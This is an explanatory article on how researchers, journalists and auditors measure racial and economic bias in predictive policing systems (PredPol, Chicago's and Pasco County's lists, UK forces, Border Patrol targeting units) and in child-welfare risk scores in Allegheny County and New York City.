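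The paper's solution is the threshold test, which estimates the officers' cut-offs directly. Its model gives each stopped driver a probability of carrying contraband and assumes that officers search when the probability exceeds a cut-off for the driver's race. For each race in each department, the model has three unknowns: the average probability, how much it varies between drivers, and the cut-off. The data provide only two numbers, the search rate and the success rate. The researchers therefore assumed that the average and the variation each combine one effect of race with one effect of department, which allowed them to pool information from all 100 departments. The estimated cut-offs were 15 percent for White drivers, 13 percent for Asian drivers, 7 percent for Black drivers and 6 percent for Hispanic drivers.

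The two tests gave opposite results for Raleigh. Officers there searched 4 percent of Black drivers and 2 percent of White drivers, and found contraband in 16 percent of the searches of Black drivers and 13 percent of those of White drivers. The outcome test therefore indicates bias against White drivers, while the threshold test indicates bias against Black drivers, with cut-offs of 6 percent for Black drivers and 9 percent for White drivers. One likely reason is that searches prompted by an officer seeing what looked like contraband were three times as common in stops of Black drivers as in stops of White drivers. These searches found contraband about half the time, which raised the average success rate for Black drivers.

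The threshold test originally took hours to run. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2017) cut this to minutes by using simpler probability curves, and extended the test to the decision to stop someone. But the test's estimates still depend on the model's form, which the data alone cannot confirm.

Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, therefore recommend a simpler method that uses only search rates and success rates. It indicates discrimination against a group if officers search that group more often but find contraband in a smaller share of those searches. If both rates are higher for the group, or both are lower, the result is inconclusive, as it would be for Black drivers in Raleigh.

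Their proof requires that one group's share of the people at each estimated chance of carrying contraband either only rises or only falls as that chance increases. Under that condition, if officers used one cut-off for everyone, the group more likely to carry contraband would be searched more often and with a higher success rate. A group searched more often but with a lower success rate must therefore face a lower cut-off. In 2.8 million stops by 56 California agencies in 2022, the test indicated discrimination against Black people by 33 agencies and against Hispanic people by 32. Nearly all the other results were inconclusive. The ordinary outcome test would have indicated bias against White people, compared with Black people, in about a third of the agencies.

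The condition can fail if officers find it easier to tell guilty from innocent people in one group than in another. *The Problem of Infra-marginality* gives an example in which officers search one group more often (71 percent versus 64 percent) and succeed less often (39 percent versus 44 percent), yet use a higher cut-off for that group. This could happen if innocent Black drivers look as nervous as guilty ones because they expect unfair treatment. Gaebler and Goel found that the condition held approximately in data on police stops, bail, lending and law schools. In simulations based on those data, their test was almost always right when it gave a definite result. Their test is therefore the better first check, although it cannot measure how large the discrimination is.

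None of these search tests measure whether police have sent too many officers to a neighbourhood. If police double patrols in a Black neighbourhood because of a forecast, and every officer applies the same standard everywhere, the tests may show no bias while innocent residents there face twice as many searches. The tests also work poorly in child protection because they need an objective outcome, such as whether there is a gun in the car. An investigator has to judge whether a messy kitchen amounts to neglect, and that judgement may be biased too.

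### Measuring exposure to patrols

For patrols, the most direct metric is exposure, the average amount of patrolling in the places where members of a group live:

Exposure = sum over all areas of (share of the group living there × patrol hours there)

This is how Eastgate and Westgate came out at 70 patrol hours for the average Black resident and 30 for the average White resident.

Averaging patrol rates over areas instead of residents can hide a racial gap. In a hypothetical example with four boxes of equal size, one contains 900 Black residents and gets a patrol every day, and another contains 100 Black residents and never gets one. The other two each contain 500 White residents and get a patrol every second day. Averaged over boxes, both groups have a patrol on half of all days. But the average Black resident lives with a patrol on 90 percent of days, and the average White resident on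 50 percent.

Semsar and colleagues averaged exposure to patrols across Baltimore neighbourhoods and classed each neighbourhood by its largest racial group. A neighbourhood with 21 Black, 20 White and 10 Latino residents is therefore classed as Black, and its White residents' exposure counts towards the Black average. Measuring exposure per resident avoids this problem, but both methods miss people whom officers stop away from home.

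Exposure alone does not show whether the patrols are excessive, because one group may live where there is more crime. Semsar and colleagues also divided each neighbourhood's share of officers by its share of crime. A neighbourhood with 6 percent of the officers and 3 percent of the crime has a ratio of 2, and they call any ratio above 1 over-policing. This ratio comes closer than the other place metrics to a comparison at equal risk, but only if police record the same share of crime in every neighbourhood.

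The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, can also measure how unequally police officers are distributed between neighbourhoods. It is 0 if every neighbourhood has the same number of officers and approaches 1 if a single neighbourhood has them all. It does not take race into account, so a city could have a high Gini coefficient and no racial gap.

Because patrols change the data, a measurement on one day may be a poor guide to the next year. Suppose that under one forecasting method the racial gap in exposure starts at 2 hours a week and grows by 0.03 hours a day, while under another it stays at 8. Over 300 days, the first method has the smaller average gap, 6.5 hours against 8, but its gap is larger after day 200 and reaches 11 by the end. Measuring how fast the gap grows, as Semsar and colleagues did by fitting a straight line to the daily figures, would reveal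 this early. They suggest tracking the average and the largest increase in unfairness over a run, along with how soon the system becomes biased and how often it breaches a set limit.

A gap can also narrow while patrols shift from one group's neighbourhoods to the other's, as happened with some gaps in Baltimore. An auditor should therefore record which group has more patrols as well as the size of the gap. Semsar and colleagues recommend that cities simulate a system on their own crime data before using it.

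## What happened where police used predictions

The simulations show how forecasts could send too many officers to one group's neighbourhoods. There is less evidence from real departments, because few of them recorded whether officers followed the forecasts. Researchers and journalists know fairly well where crime was predicted and who lived there. They know much less about whether police then stopped or arrested more people, and officers may ignore even heavily skewed predictions.

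### The Los Angeles experiment

Between November 2011 and January 2013, patrol officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department received a daily map marked with 20 boxes and were asked to spend their spare time in those areas. On some days the boxes were chosen by PredPol's algorithm, and on others by a division analyst using the division's existing crime maps and intelligence. The kind of map was assigned at random, and officers did not know which kind they had. Both kinds targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

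*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reports that, at average patrol times in the trial, crime fell by 7.4 percent with the algorithm's maps and 3.5 percent with the analysts' maps, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. The R Street Institute points out that several of the researchers had a financial stake in PredPol, and that a RAND trial of a forecasting model in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime.

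Brantingham and colleagues counted arrests by race on the same days. They scaled up North Hollywood's counts for algorithm days because the division had fewer such days.

| Division | Arrests, analyst days | Arrests, algorithm days | Black share, analyst days | Black share, algorithm days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 1,016 | 1,092 | 11.5% | 10.8% |
| North Hollywood | 1,614 | 1,531 | 14.9% | 14.9% |
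| Southwest | 2,840 | 2,702 | 66.4% | 67.3% |

The racial mix of arrests was almost the same whether an analyst or the algorithm had drawn the map, and a statistical test across the three divisions found no significant difference. But these totals cover whole divisions, and the boxes on the map were a tiny part of each. Only about 3 percent of arrests on analyst days and 6 percent on algorithm days happened inside the boxes, so even a large racial skew there would hardly have changed the racial mix for the whole division.

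Inside the boxes, arrests roughly doubled on algorithm days, from 169 to 326 across the three divisions. Arrests of Black people rose from 82 to 182, of Latino people from 67 to 112 and of White people from 20 to 32. The change in the racial breakdown of these arrests was not statistically significant either, but the numbers are small. In Southwest, the Black share of arrests inside the boxes was about 6 percentage points higher on algorithm days, with a margin of error of at least 11 points, so the experiment could have missed a substantial change.

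Brantingham and his co-authors attribute the doubling to better forecasts. The algorithm's boxes had about two to three times as much recorded crime as the analysts' boxes, so arrests per crime were unchanged in two divisions and fell in Foothill, from 14.9 to 8.5 percent. Better forecasts probably explain most of the doubling. But if some of those crimes were recorded only because an officer was there to discover them, the comparison would understate any increase in enforcement.

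The experiment also had no days without a map, so it could test whether the algorithm led to more unequal arrests than the analysts did, but not whether both led to unequal arrests. If officers in Southwest had arrested Black residents twice as often as their offending warranted, whichever map they used, the racial mix of arrests would have looked the same on both kinds of day. The researchers acknowledge that they could not tell whether the arrests themselves were biased.

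Arrests also made up only 1.6 percent of the department's contacts with the public, which numbered about 1.5 million a year. The researchers think it unlikely that the forecasts increased stops without increasing arrests, because a smaller share of stops would then have to end in arrest. But that share would fall if officers in a marked box began stopping people on weaker grounds.

In the Pittsburgh experiment, which used forecasts of serious violent crime, researchers found no over-arrest of racial minorities during the study period. In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2023) used the locations of prediction boxes, crimes and arrests in a large urban jurisdiction, along with features of its patrol policy, to isolate the effect of the police presence that the algorithm caused. That presence reduced serious property crime, but it also had racially disproportionate effects on arrests, both for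 serious violent crimes and for traffic incidents, in which officers have more discretion.

Jabri's result does not contradict the Los Angeles one. The Los Angeles experiment compared two ways of choosing where to send officers, while Jabri estimated the effect of officers going to the algorithm's boxes at all. The experiment is therefore more useful to a city deciding whether to replace its analysts with software, and Jabri's estimate is more useful to people who live on a marked block.

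Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in April 2020. Brantingham and his co-authors had limited their conclusion to forecasts of reported burglaries and car crime, and thought pessimism might be justified if a department added arrests, discretionary offences or personal information to the data. By 2018 some of PredPol's other customers were adding such data.

### Where PredPol's predictions fell

In 2020 journalists at Gizmodo found that a page on the Los Angeles police website linked to an unsecured PredPol server, which held more than seven million predictions for dozens of agencies. Gizmodo and The Markup kept only the predictions for 38 American police and sheriff's departments that had at least six months of data, and only those from the dates when each department was a customer. This left 5.9 million predictions, made between February 2018 and January 2021.

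The Markup matched each prediction to a census block group, an area of 600 to 3,000 people. For each jurisdiction, it compared the residents of the most-targeted areas, the 5 percent of block groups with the most predictions, to the whole population. In at least 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, the most-targeted areas had a larger share of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. White residents were over-represented in the most-targeted areas in eight jurisdictions and in the least-targeted areas in 28. On average, the Black share of the population was 28 percent higher in the most-targeted areas than in the jurisdiction as a whole, the Latino share was 16 percent higher, and the White share was 17 percent lower.

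The pattern was the same for income. In 27 jurisdictions, the most-targeted areas had disproportionately many households earning less than $45,000. Predictions were especially concentrated on public housing. At the Sweet Union Apartments in Jacksonville, Texas, the software predicted 3,276 assaults in 614 days, or about five a day. Police made 31 arrests there during that period, only four of them for assault or domestic violence. PredPol said Jacksonville had set up too many daily shifts, which produced repeat predictions.

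The overall relationship was weaker than these examples suggest. Within a typical jurisdiction, the correlation between an area's predictions and its Black population was 0.16, and with low-income households it was 0.27, where 1 is a perfect match. Ten jurisdictions did not follow the pattern. In some of them, many predictions fell on shopping-centre car parks or main roads in affluent White areas, and the analysis attributed those predictions to the people living nearby.

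Block groups are much larger than PredPol's boxes, so the real skew could have been greater or smaller. The Markup checked this using 2010 census figures for individual blocks in 135 block groups whose populations had changed little since. In about two-thirds of them, the most-targeted blocks had a higher share of Black or Latino residents than the block group as a whole. In one mostly White part of Northridge, in Los Angeles, every prediction was for a block where nearly all residents were Latino.

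PredPol accepted that the predictions appeared to be its own but called the data erroneous and incomplete. MacDonald, its chief executive, said that if some areas got more prediction boxes, it was because people there reported more crime. When The Markup asked him about the disparities, he said the predictions helped to protect the neighbourhoods where people were most likely to become victims.

MacDonald's reply could be correct without settling whether the predictions were fair. The Markup compared predictions with population, which gives only the raw gap. But his explanation relies on crime reports, and the federal victimisation survey suggests that people earning $50,000 or more a year report crimes 12 percent less often than those earning $25,000 or less. A forecast that followed reports perfectly would therefore somewhat overstate crime in poor areas, though a 12 percent gap is far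 too small to explain why some areas had thousands of predictions and others had none.

PredPol's founders had already found a similar pattern in a 2018 simulation of Indianapolis, in which Latino residents would have received two to four times as much patrol as White residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. PredPol did not give the study to its customers. MacDonald said the researchers had done it independently of the company.

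The leaked data show what the software recommended but include very little about what officers did. Arrest rates were higher in the areas with the most predictions, but they were no higher there on days with a forecast, so the arrests may have preceded the predictions. The software made 2,900 predictions in 29 months for the Buena Vista housing complex in Elgin, Illinois, compared with 154 for a mostly White area four miles away. The deputy police chief, Adam Schuessler, called the software "bias-by-proxy", but said officers were at Buena Vista because of other police programmes aimed at the complex.

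### Half a percent in Plainfield

Only the police department in Plainfield, a New Jersey city of about 54,000 people, released useful records of when officers had been inside the boxes. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) used them to check 23,631 predictions from 2018. It counted a prediction as correct if someone reported the predicted type of crime in the box at any time during the shift, which lasted more than 11 hours. Fewer than 100 predictions were correct, or less than half a percent. The rate was 0.6 percent for robbery and aggravated assault and 0.1 percent for burglary.

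The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) left out the 129 boxes that officers had visited, because when no crime follows a visit, nobody can tell whether the forecast was wrong or the officer deterred the crime. Including those boxes made no significant difference to the results.

The success rate was low partly because the software made so many predictions. It marked about 80 boxes a day in Plainfield, where residents never reported more than 22 crimes of all types in one day, so most predictions had to fail. Judging the forecasts would require knowing how often crimes occurred in other boxes of the same size.

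The figure matters more for how patrols would have affected residents. If officers had visited every box, more than 99 percent of the visits would have been to places where nobody reported the predicted crime during that shift. David Weisburd, a criminologist who reviewed an early paper by PredPol's founders, told The Markup that predicting crimes where they don't occur is destructive, because bad things can happen when police go somewhere.

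Plainfield's officers mostly did not go to the predicted boxes. Captain David Guarino said he did not think the department had used the software much, if at all, and officials attributed the 129 visits to chance, since patrol cars pass through most of a small city. No arrest in a box could have resulted from a prediction. A retired sergeant said in a testimonial on the company's website that he had trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes, but the records support Guarino. The Markup asked the other 37 departments whether any arrest had come directly from a prediction, and none could name one.

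Los Angeles officers responded unevenly to the predictions too. The police commission's inspector general found that they spent less than a minute in most of the boxes they visited, though they occasionally stayed for over an hour. Such a short visit is unlikely to produce an arrest or prevent a burglary.

Plainfield dropped PredPol, and the company, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking took over its customers and hired its engineers but said it had not bought the crime-prediction code. Some departments had already lost interest in forecasts. San Ramon, California, subscribed to the cheapest version of Geolitica's product, which recorded where officers had been and made no predictions.

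### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

Residents are no worse off if an officer ignores a place-based forecast. But a person on a police list can face consequences even if no officer visits them, because officers may check the list when they stop someone or investigate a crime.

Chicago's first list, from 2013, had 426 people, few enough for commanders to know the names. Later versions gave nearly 400,000 people with a recent arrest a risk score from 0 to 500. The model's eight inputs included a person's age at the latest arrest, how often he had been shot or assaulted, his arrests for violence, drugs and illegal guns, and whether police had recorded him as a gang member. Being young and having been a victim both raised the score, so a 19-year-old who had been shot twice could score very high with a short criminal record.

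Race was not an input. According to The Markup, the *Chicago Sun-Times* obtained the scores in 2017 and found that 85 percent of the people with the highest scores were Black men, some with no record of violence. Black people are less than a third of the city's population, but most of its homicide victims are Black men, so population is a poor benchmark for a list meant to predict shootings. Part of the 85 percent reflects that danger, and another part could come from the drug and gun arrests and the gang labels, which depend on whom officers chose to stop and search. Nobody has published an estimate of how large each part is.

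RAND researchers Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood evaluated the first list in *Predictions Put into Practice* (2016). The police meant the list to prevent violence, partly by visiting people on it to warn them and offer help. The researchers matched the 426 people on the list with others who were not on it but had similar characteristics, criminal histories and social networks. Being on the list made no significant difference to a person's chance of being shot or killed, but people on it were 2.88 times as likely as their matches to be arrested for a shooting.

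The researchers suspect that some officers used the list to find suspects after a shooting, which would not be surprising, since commanders had received little guidance on what to do with the names. The extra arrests may mean that the list helped detectives solve crimes. But detectives may instead have looked first at people on the list, arresting some who were innocent and missing guilty people who were not on it. The study counted arrests, not convictions, so it cannot show which happened.

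The list was also too short to include many of the people who would be killed. Of 405 people killed in Chicago in the year after it came into use, three were on it. People on the list were still killed at roughly 47 times the city's average rate. That is far below the model's estimate of 500 times, though with only three deaths the true figure is very uncertain.

Chicago is the best-documented case of predictions about individuals leading to more arrests. RAND did not compare the effect by race, and the evidence on the racial make-up of the scores comes from a different source and a later version of the list. The police department shut the programme down in November 2019. In January 2020 the city's inspector general criticised the scores for being unreliable and for counting arrests that had never led to a conviction.

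### Pasco County's lists

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, went much further in acting on its list. It gave people points for being a suspect and for arrests, even when prosecutors later dropped the charges. It then raised the scores of those who appeared in several police reports, even as a witness or victim. Deputies made more than 12,500 checks on people they had listed, according to a 2020 *Tampa Bay Times* investigation summarised by The Markup. The list had about 1,000 names, so deputies checked on each person more than 12 times on average.

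At least one in ten people on the list were minors, many with only one or two arrests. The newspaper described a 15-year-old whose home deputies visited 21 times in less than five months, after a single arrest for stealing motorised bicycles from a garage. Deputies also fined families for uncut grass or missing house numbers when they found no crime.

The office kept a separate list of schoolchildren it considered likely to become criminals. It used grades, attendance and discipline records from the school district, and records of child abuse and neglect from the state's child-welfare agency. The list had about 420 names in 2020. The office could list a boy because he had failed a class and a parent had beaten him. The sheriff's office said it used this information to help officers stationed in schools offer mentoring and support. It did not tell the children or their parents that the children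 were on the list.

A police list that counts child-protection records as a sign of future crime will carry over the racial disparity in those records, although the children in them did nothing to create them.

Four residents sued the sheriff over the checks in 2021, and the school district cut off access to its records the same year. The sheriff's office had stopped the checks by 2023. In a December 2024 settlement, it admitted that it had violated the residents' constitutional rights, paid them $105,000 and promised not to restart the programme.

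In Pasco, the list clearly led to police contact, because the programme consisted of visiting listed people at home. The figures on visits show that deputies intruded heavily on these people, but without a breakdown by race, they don't show whether Black or Latino residents had more visits than White residents with similar records.

### Police forces in the United Kingdom

*Automated Racism* (2025), a report by Amnesty International UK, found that at least 33 British police forces, nearly three-quarters of the total, had used predictive systems. Thirty-two had used place-based tools, and 11 had scored or profiled individuals. The 33 forces include past as well as current users.

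London's Metropolitan Police runs a Violence Harm Assessment that draws on intelligence reports and can include people who have never committed an offence. Essex Police built a model of knife crime and violence using data on people's associates, mental health and drug use. West Midlands Police has mapped predicted knife crime since 2021 and serious violence since 2022. The money came from a Home Office programme that funds patrols in high-crime areas. Amnesty reports that the West Midlands system was wrong eight times out of ten.

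Most of Amnesty's evidence of racial disparity concerns stop and search. In the year to March 2023, police stopped and searched 24.5 of every 1,000 Black people and 5.9 of every 1,000 White people. In the West Midlands in 2024, the rates were 10.3 and 2.3. Lambeth, in south London, had risk-terrain forecasts from September 2020. Between December 2020 and October 2021, police there searched Black people more than four times as often as White people, and 80 percent of the searches led to no further action.

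These figures show a large disparity in places where police used predictions, but they do not show that the predictions caused it. The national rates give a ratio of about 4.2, close to those for Lambeth and the West Midlands. In Southwark, which also had the risk-terrain forecasts, Black people were 3.3 times as likely as White people to be searched, and Amnesty puts the ratio in Essex at nearly three. If the tools had made searches much more unequal, the ratio would probably be higher where police used them, or have risen after police adopted them. Comparing the same streets before and after forecasting began, alongside similar streets without forecasts, would show whether the tools had this effect, but Amnesty's figures do not include such a comparison.

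Evidence about gang databases relates more directly to the predictions themselves, because it shows who was listed. A 2016 study found that 89 percent of people on Greater Manchester Police's gang database were from ethnic minorities, according to Prolific North's *Amnesty accuses Greater Manchester Police of “supercharging racism” with tech*. Amnesty says that the force could add someone on the basis of suspicion or perception, and that the force had barred people from a cultural event because it thought they had gang links. Being listed could therefore restrict what a person was allowed to do, even if no officer searched them.

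The National Police Chiefs' Council told Computer Weekly that forces use data to make the most of limited resources, which can include concentrating officers where people report the most crime. PredPol made the same argument, but it does not apply to lists built from associates or suspicion. The Home Office did not respond to the magazine on the record.

Amnesty wants the government to prohibit these systems, and a group of MPs proposed a ban as an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill in 2025, Computer Weekly reported. In August 2025 the government instead announced £4 million towards an interactive map, due by 2030, that would combine police, council and social-services data to forecast where crime will happen in England and Wales. The Home Office's January 2026 white paper on police reform added £115 million over three years for police use of AI in general, including a national centre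 called Police.AI. The Ministry of Justice has also worked on a model, which it described as research only, to predict which people with criminal records might kill.

Evidence that British predictive policing tools reduce crime is weak. Amnesty found no conclusive evidence of this in the Essex pilot or in later studies of how the force used its maps. Hot spots policing has better support, but the benefit comes from putting officers in places with a lot of crime, which a force can find with an ordinary map of past reports. To justify a forecasting system, the government would need to show that the system finds places or people that simpler methods miss.

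### Border Patrol's targeting teams

In the most recent American system, Border Patrol agents look for financial activity and other patterns that they associate with smuggling, then alert local police. The system does not score neighbourhoods or people with a criminal record. *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* (Cox, 2026) identified two units that do this work, called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams, one in the Spokane sector, near the Canadian border, and the other in the Laredo sector in Texas.

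Cox's evidence comes from the case of Kyle Olson, whom the Montana Highway Patrol stopped on Interstate 90 one night in May 2026. A sergeant told him that his number plate was partly obstructed. Olson was driving to Wisconsin with cannabis products from the licensed California farm where he worked. Police charged him with driving under the influence, and later with possessing drugs with intent to distribute.

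During the court case, Olson's side received a Homeland Security document written by a Border Patrol agent on the Spokane team. The agent wrote that he had seen financial patterns "commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity" in restricted systems. Techdirt's *DHS Feeding Citizens’ Bank Records To Predictive Policing Units* (2026) objects that outsiders cannot see what the teams count as suspicious. It also says the records were collected in bulk and run through an algorithm. The document does not establish this, because the agent's description would also fit someone who looked through a database and formed a hunch.

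The teams belong to a larger programme that the Associated Press described in November 2025. Border Patrol used hidden licence-plate readers to follow drivers' routes, using its own criteria, according to PBS's *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with suspicious travel patterns*. Former officials said the agency tried to keep the readers out of police reports and court papers, and had even proposed dropping charges to avoid disclosing them. According to CBS News, which also carried the investigation, drivers were typically told they had been stopped for reasons such as speeding, failing to signal or having a dangling air freshener.

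A document in Olson's case shows that a prediction led to a particular stop, evidence that was missing for the 38 PredPol jurisdictions. But the case provides no evidence about racial disparities. Nobody has published a count of the stops police make on the teams' information, or a racial breakdown of the people stopped or of those the teams select. Latino drivers could be overrepresented in either group, since routes near the Mexican border and patterns such as frequent cash transfers abroad may be more common among them, but no one outside the agency can check.

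The secrecy would also keep an ordinary audit from identifying these stops. Researchers who study traffic stops use the reason the officer wrote down. In these cases that reason would be an obstructed plate, so the stop would look like any other. A state could record the race of every driver its officers stopped and still be unable to tell which stops began with Border Patrol.

The agency defended the programme to 404 Media, and neither the agency nor the government has announced an end to it. In October 2026, the privacy group EPIC reported in *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data* that the agency had refused to say how it obtained the financial records. EPIC called on lawmakers to restrict federal agencies' use of predictive policing and of financial and travel data.

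## What family risk scores measure

Border Patrol keeps its criteria secret, but Allegheny County published the inputs to its family risk score and gave outside auditors the weights, so outsiders can check what the score measures. A high score means that a child's records resemble those of children whom a court later removed from home.

### How the Allegheny tool builds a score

The county has rebuilt its tool several times. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes the second version, which screeners began using in late 2018. The developers started with 82,211 records from referrals made between April 2010 and July 2014, with one record for each child on each referral. They kept the 45,801 records in which screeners had ordered an investigation, and checked whether a court removed the child within two years.

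They linked these records to birth certificates and to county files on child protection, jail, juvenile probation and behavioural health (mental-health and addiction services). This gave them 451 possible inputs. They then used LASSO, a form of regression that sets the weights of less useful inputs to zero, which left 126.

Suppose someone calls about a six-year-old girl with a fourteen-year-old brother. The software looks up everyone named on the referral. For the girl, it records values such as the number of referrals about her in the past 90 days, the months her father spent in the county jail in the past year, and whether Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes, paid for her birth. It multiplies each value by its weight and converts the total into a probability of removal. It then does the same for her brother.

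The screener sees a score from 1 to 20 instead of these probabilities. The developers ranked the children in their test data by predicted risk and divided them into 20 equal groups, so a score of 20 puts a child in the range of the riskiest 5 percent. Only about 55 percent of the test referrals that scored 20 led to a placement within two years. The steps on the scale are uneven. *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018) points out that two children who both score 19 can differ more in risk than a child who scores 6 and one who scores 10.

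If a girl scores 9 and her brother scores 18, the referral counts as high-risk, even if the caller was worried only about her. By design, 15 percent of the children in the test data score 18 or more. But one such child is enough to make the whole referral high-risk, and 24 percent of referrals fell under the high-risk protocol, which makes investigation the default. Another 4 percent fell under the low-risk protocol, and screeners had full discretion over the remaining 72 percent. The county later extended the low-risk protocol to households where no child scores above 12 and every child is at least seven.

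A supervisor who overrides the high-risk default has to explain why in writing. Under the first version of the tool, supervisors often overrode the default, and staff investigated only 61 percent of the referrals in the top category.

The developers measured accuracy by the chance that a child who was later removed had a higher score than a child who was not. A coin toss would give 50 percent. The second version reached 76 percent overall, with 74 percent for Black children and 77 percent for other children. The developers originally reported 77 to 78 percent for the first version, but siblings had ended up in both the training and test data, which made the test too easy. The county later lowered that first-version figure to 70 percent.

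### Why the county predicts removal

According to Allegheny County DHS's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), the developers would have preferred to predict serious harm but had too few cases to train a model. In nearly five years, only 21 children died or nearly died from maltreatment more than 50 days after a call about them. Confirmed maltreatment was no better as a label, because the county had no meaningful definition of it for neglect referrals, which are the majority.

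The first version of the tool also predicted whether someone would call again about a child after screeners had closed a referral. The county dropped this prediction, partly because parents in custody disputes may call repeatedly about the same thing. Referrals are also the most racially unequal step in the county's process, so a model that predicted them would give too many Black children high scores.

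Removals are easy to observe and much more common than deaths. Courts placed 13 percent of screened-in children in foster care within two years. Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and their co-authors add that call screeners do not decide on removals, so they cannot directly make the model's prediction come true. Allegheny County's Department of Human Services makes a stronger claim in its *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). It argues that removal is reasonably independent of the agency because a judge decides and the parents, the child and the county all have lawyers.

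Judges are only partly independent of the agency, because they rule only on the families it brings to court and rely heavily on what its investigators found. If Allegheny's officials, like Michigan's, removed Black children more readily than White children in equal danger, even a model that predicted removals perfectly would give the Black children higher scores. Vaithianathan and colleagues accept that this concern is valid and that the tool may be predicting how the system responds. Yet Allegheny County DHS's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm.

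To test whether the score also predicts harm, the developers linked it to records from the hospital that most of the county's children use. They compared the odds of a hospital visit after a high-risk referral with the odds after other referrals. They included cancer as a check, since a score that measures maltreatment should not predict cancer.

| Reason for hospital visit | Odds ratio, Black children | Odds ratio, other children |
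|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Injury from abuse | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 0.90 | 1.68 |

A high score does predict injuries, an outcome that doesn't depend on a court's decision, but the link is weaker for Black children. This could be because removals overstate the danger in Black families, or because Black children with lower scores also have many injuries. In the cancer check, the developers found no strong link between scores and cancer visits across all children, and concluded that the tool identifies only children at risk of abuse-related injuries. But among children who are not Black, a high score predicted cancer visits about as strongly as it predicted injuries from abuse, so their scores may partly reflect poor health or greater use of that hospital.

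### How the inputs carry race and poverty

The county left race out because adding it barely improved accuracy. (*How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool*, an article by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, names race as an input, but the county's published list does not include it.) Race may have added little because other inputs already carried much of the same information. The county gives criminal history as an example of an input that may be correlated with race because of institutional bias. Up to the end of 2017, 47 percent of Black children scored 15 or more, compared with 39 percent of White children.

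Poverty affects the scores through the choice of databases. Suppose two mothers have depression, and one sees a private therapist through her employer's insurance while the other goes to a county clinic. Only the second mother has a behavioural-health record that the tool can use. In April 2017, about 10 percent of referrals received no score, because the county held nothing beyond basic facts such as age and address on anyone involved. Under the tool's first version, screeners investigated 23 percent of referrals without a score, compared with 31 percent of those with low scores. The calls may have differed in seriousness, but screeners also had less reason to worry about a family with no public records.

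The county replies that using public services does not always raise a score. Under the first version, 45 percent of families who received public benefits scored lower than similar families who did not. The second version dropped benefit records because the data had changed, but it still used the local poverty rate and whether Medicaid or private insurance had paid for the child's birth.

### The ACLU and HRDAG audit

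In 2021 the county gave the American Civil Liberties Union and HRDAG the model's training data and weights, along with three months of records from the tool in use. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* reports their audit of a slightly updated second version of the tool, which the county has since replaced.

The auditors first compared ways of presenting the same predictions. When each child had a separate score, similar shares of Black and other families received each score, except at 1 and 20. When each household had a single label, as in the county's protocol, 33 percent of Black households were labeled high-risk, compared with 20 percent of others. Black households also scored higher than other households with the same number of children. Showing screeners each household's highest score therefore widened the racial gap without changing the prediction for any child.

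Some inputs record whether something has ever happened to a person. A father who spent a week in jail fifteen years ago still counts as having been in jail, even if no conviction followed.

| At least one person on the referral has ever | Black households | Other households |
|---|---|---|
| been in the county jail | 65% | 40% |
| been on juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| been eligible for certain public benefits | 97% | 80% |

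The more people a referral names, the more likely it is that one of them has such a record. These inputs therefore affect large households most, especially when the screener sees only the highest score.

The auditors retrained the model without these inputs to test how much its accuracy depended on them. Accuracy fell from 73.9 to 73.7 percent on the developers' own measure. It fell by the same amount when they removed only the juvenile probation data. Removing all the "ever" inputs, juvenile probation data and behavioural-health data together lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

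Among referrals naming at least five people, the tool recommended investigation for 47.4 percent of Black households and 30 percent of others. The county could have dropped the "ever" inputs with almost no loss of accuracy, but this would have narrowed the gap only from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points.

The auditors also found people whose inputs differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had ever used behavioural-health services. Those with that record scored up to three points higher, enough to move a family from 15 to the high-risk threshold of 18. The Associated Press reported in *Allegheny County child welfare algorithm faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023) that concern about discrimination against disabled parents led to a federal inquiry.

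The household figures are raw disparities, and the auditors did not set out to judge whether the tool was fair. The retraining results are more useful to the county because they show that it had a choice between almost equally accurate models. But the auditors measured accuracy against removals, so their results cannot show which model is better at finding children in danger.

The auditors asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 and had received none when they published. The county had earlier defended the tool by saying that any system will wrongly flag some families, and that it expected the tool to make fewer such errors than screeners working without it. It also said it would limit the stigma by controlling who could see the scores.

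### New York City's model of severe harm

New York City chose a label closer to the harm that agencies want to prevent. In 2018, its Administration for Children's Services (ACS) began using a model it had built to estimate a child's chance of severe injury. The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* describes the model based on an internal audit that ACS released after a records request.

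ACS opens tens of thousands of investigations a year but can review only 200 or 300 cases a month. The model selects cases for these reviews. A senior specialist may then tell the investigators to interview more relatives, refer the family to services, or consult the agency's lawyers and clinical experts. ACS staff make all decisions about removal, whether or not a case is reviewed.

The developers trained the model on cases from 2013 and 2014 that ended in severe harm to a child. The model uses 279 variables, including the mother's age, the number and ages of siblings, the caretaker's physical and mental health, and the number and length of earlier calls about the child. It leaves out race but includes the family's borough, zoning area and community district. The agency's analysts say these location variables may be partial proxies for race.

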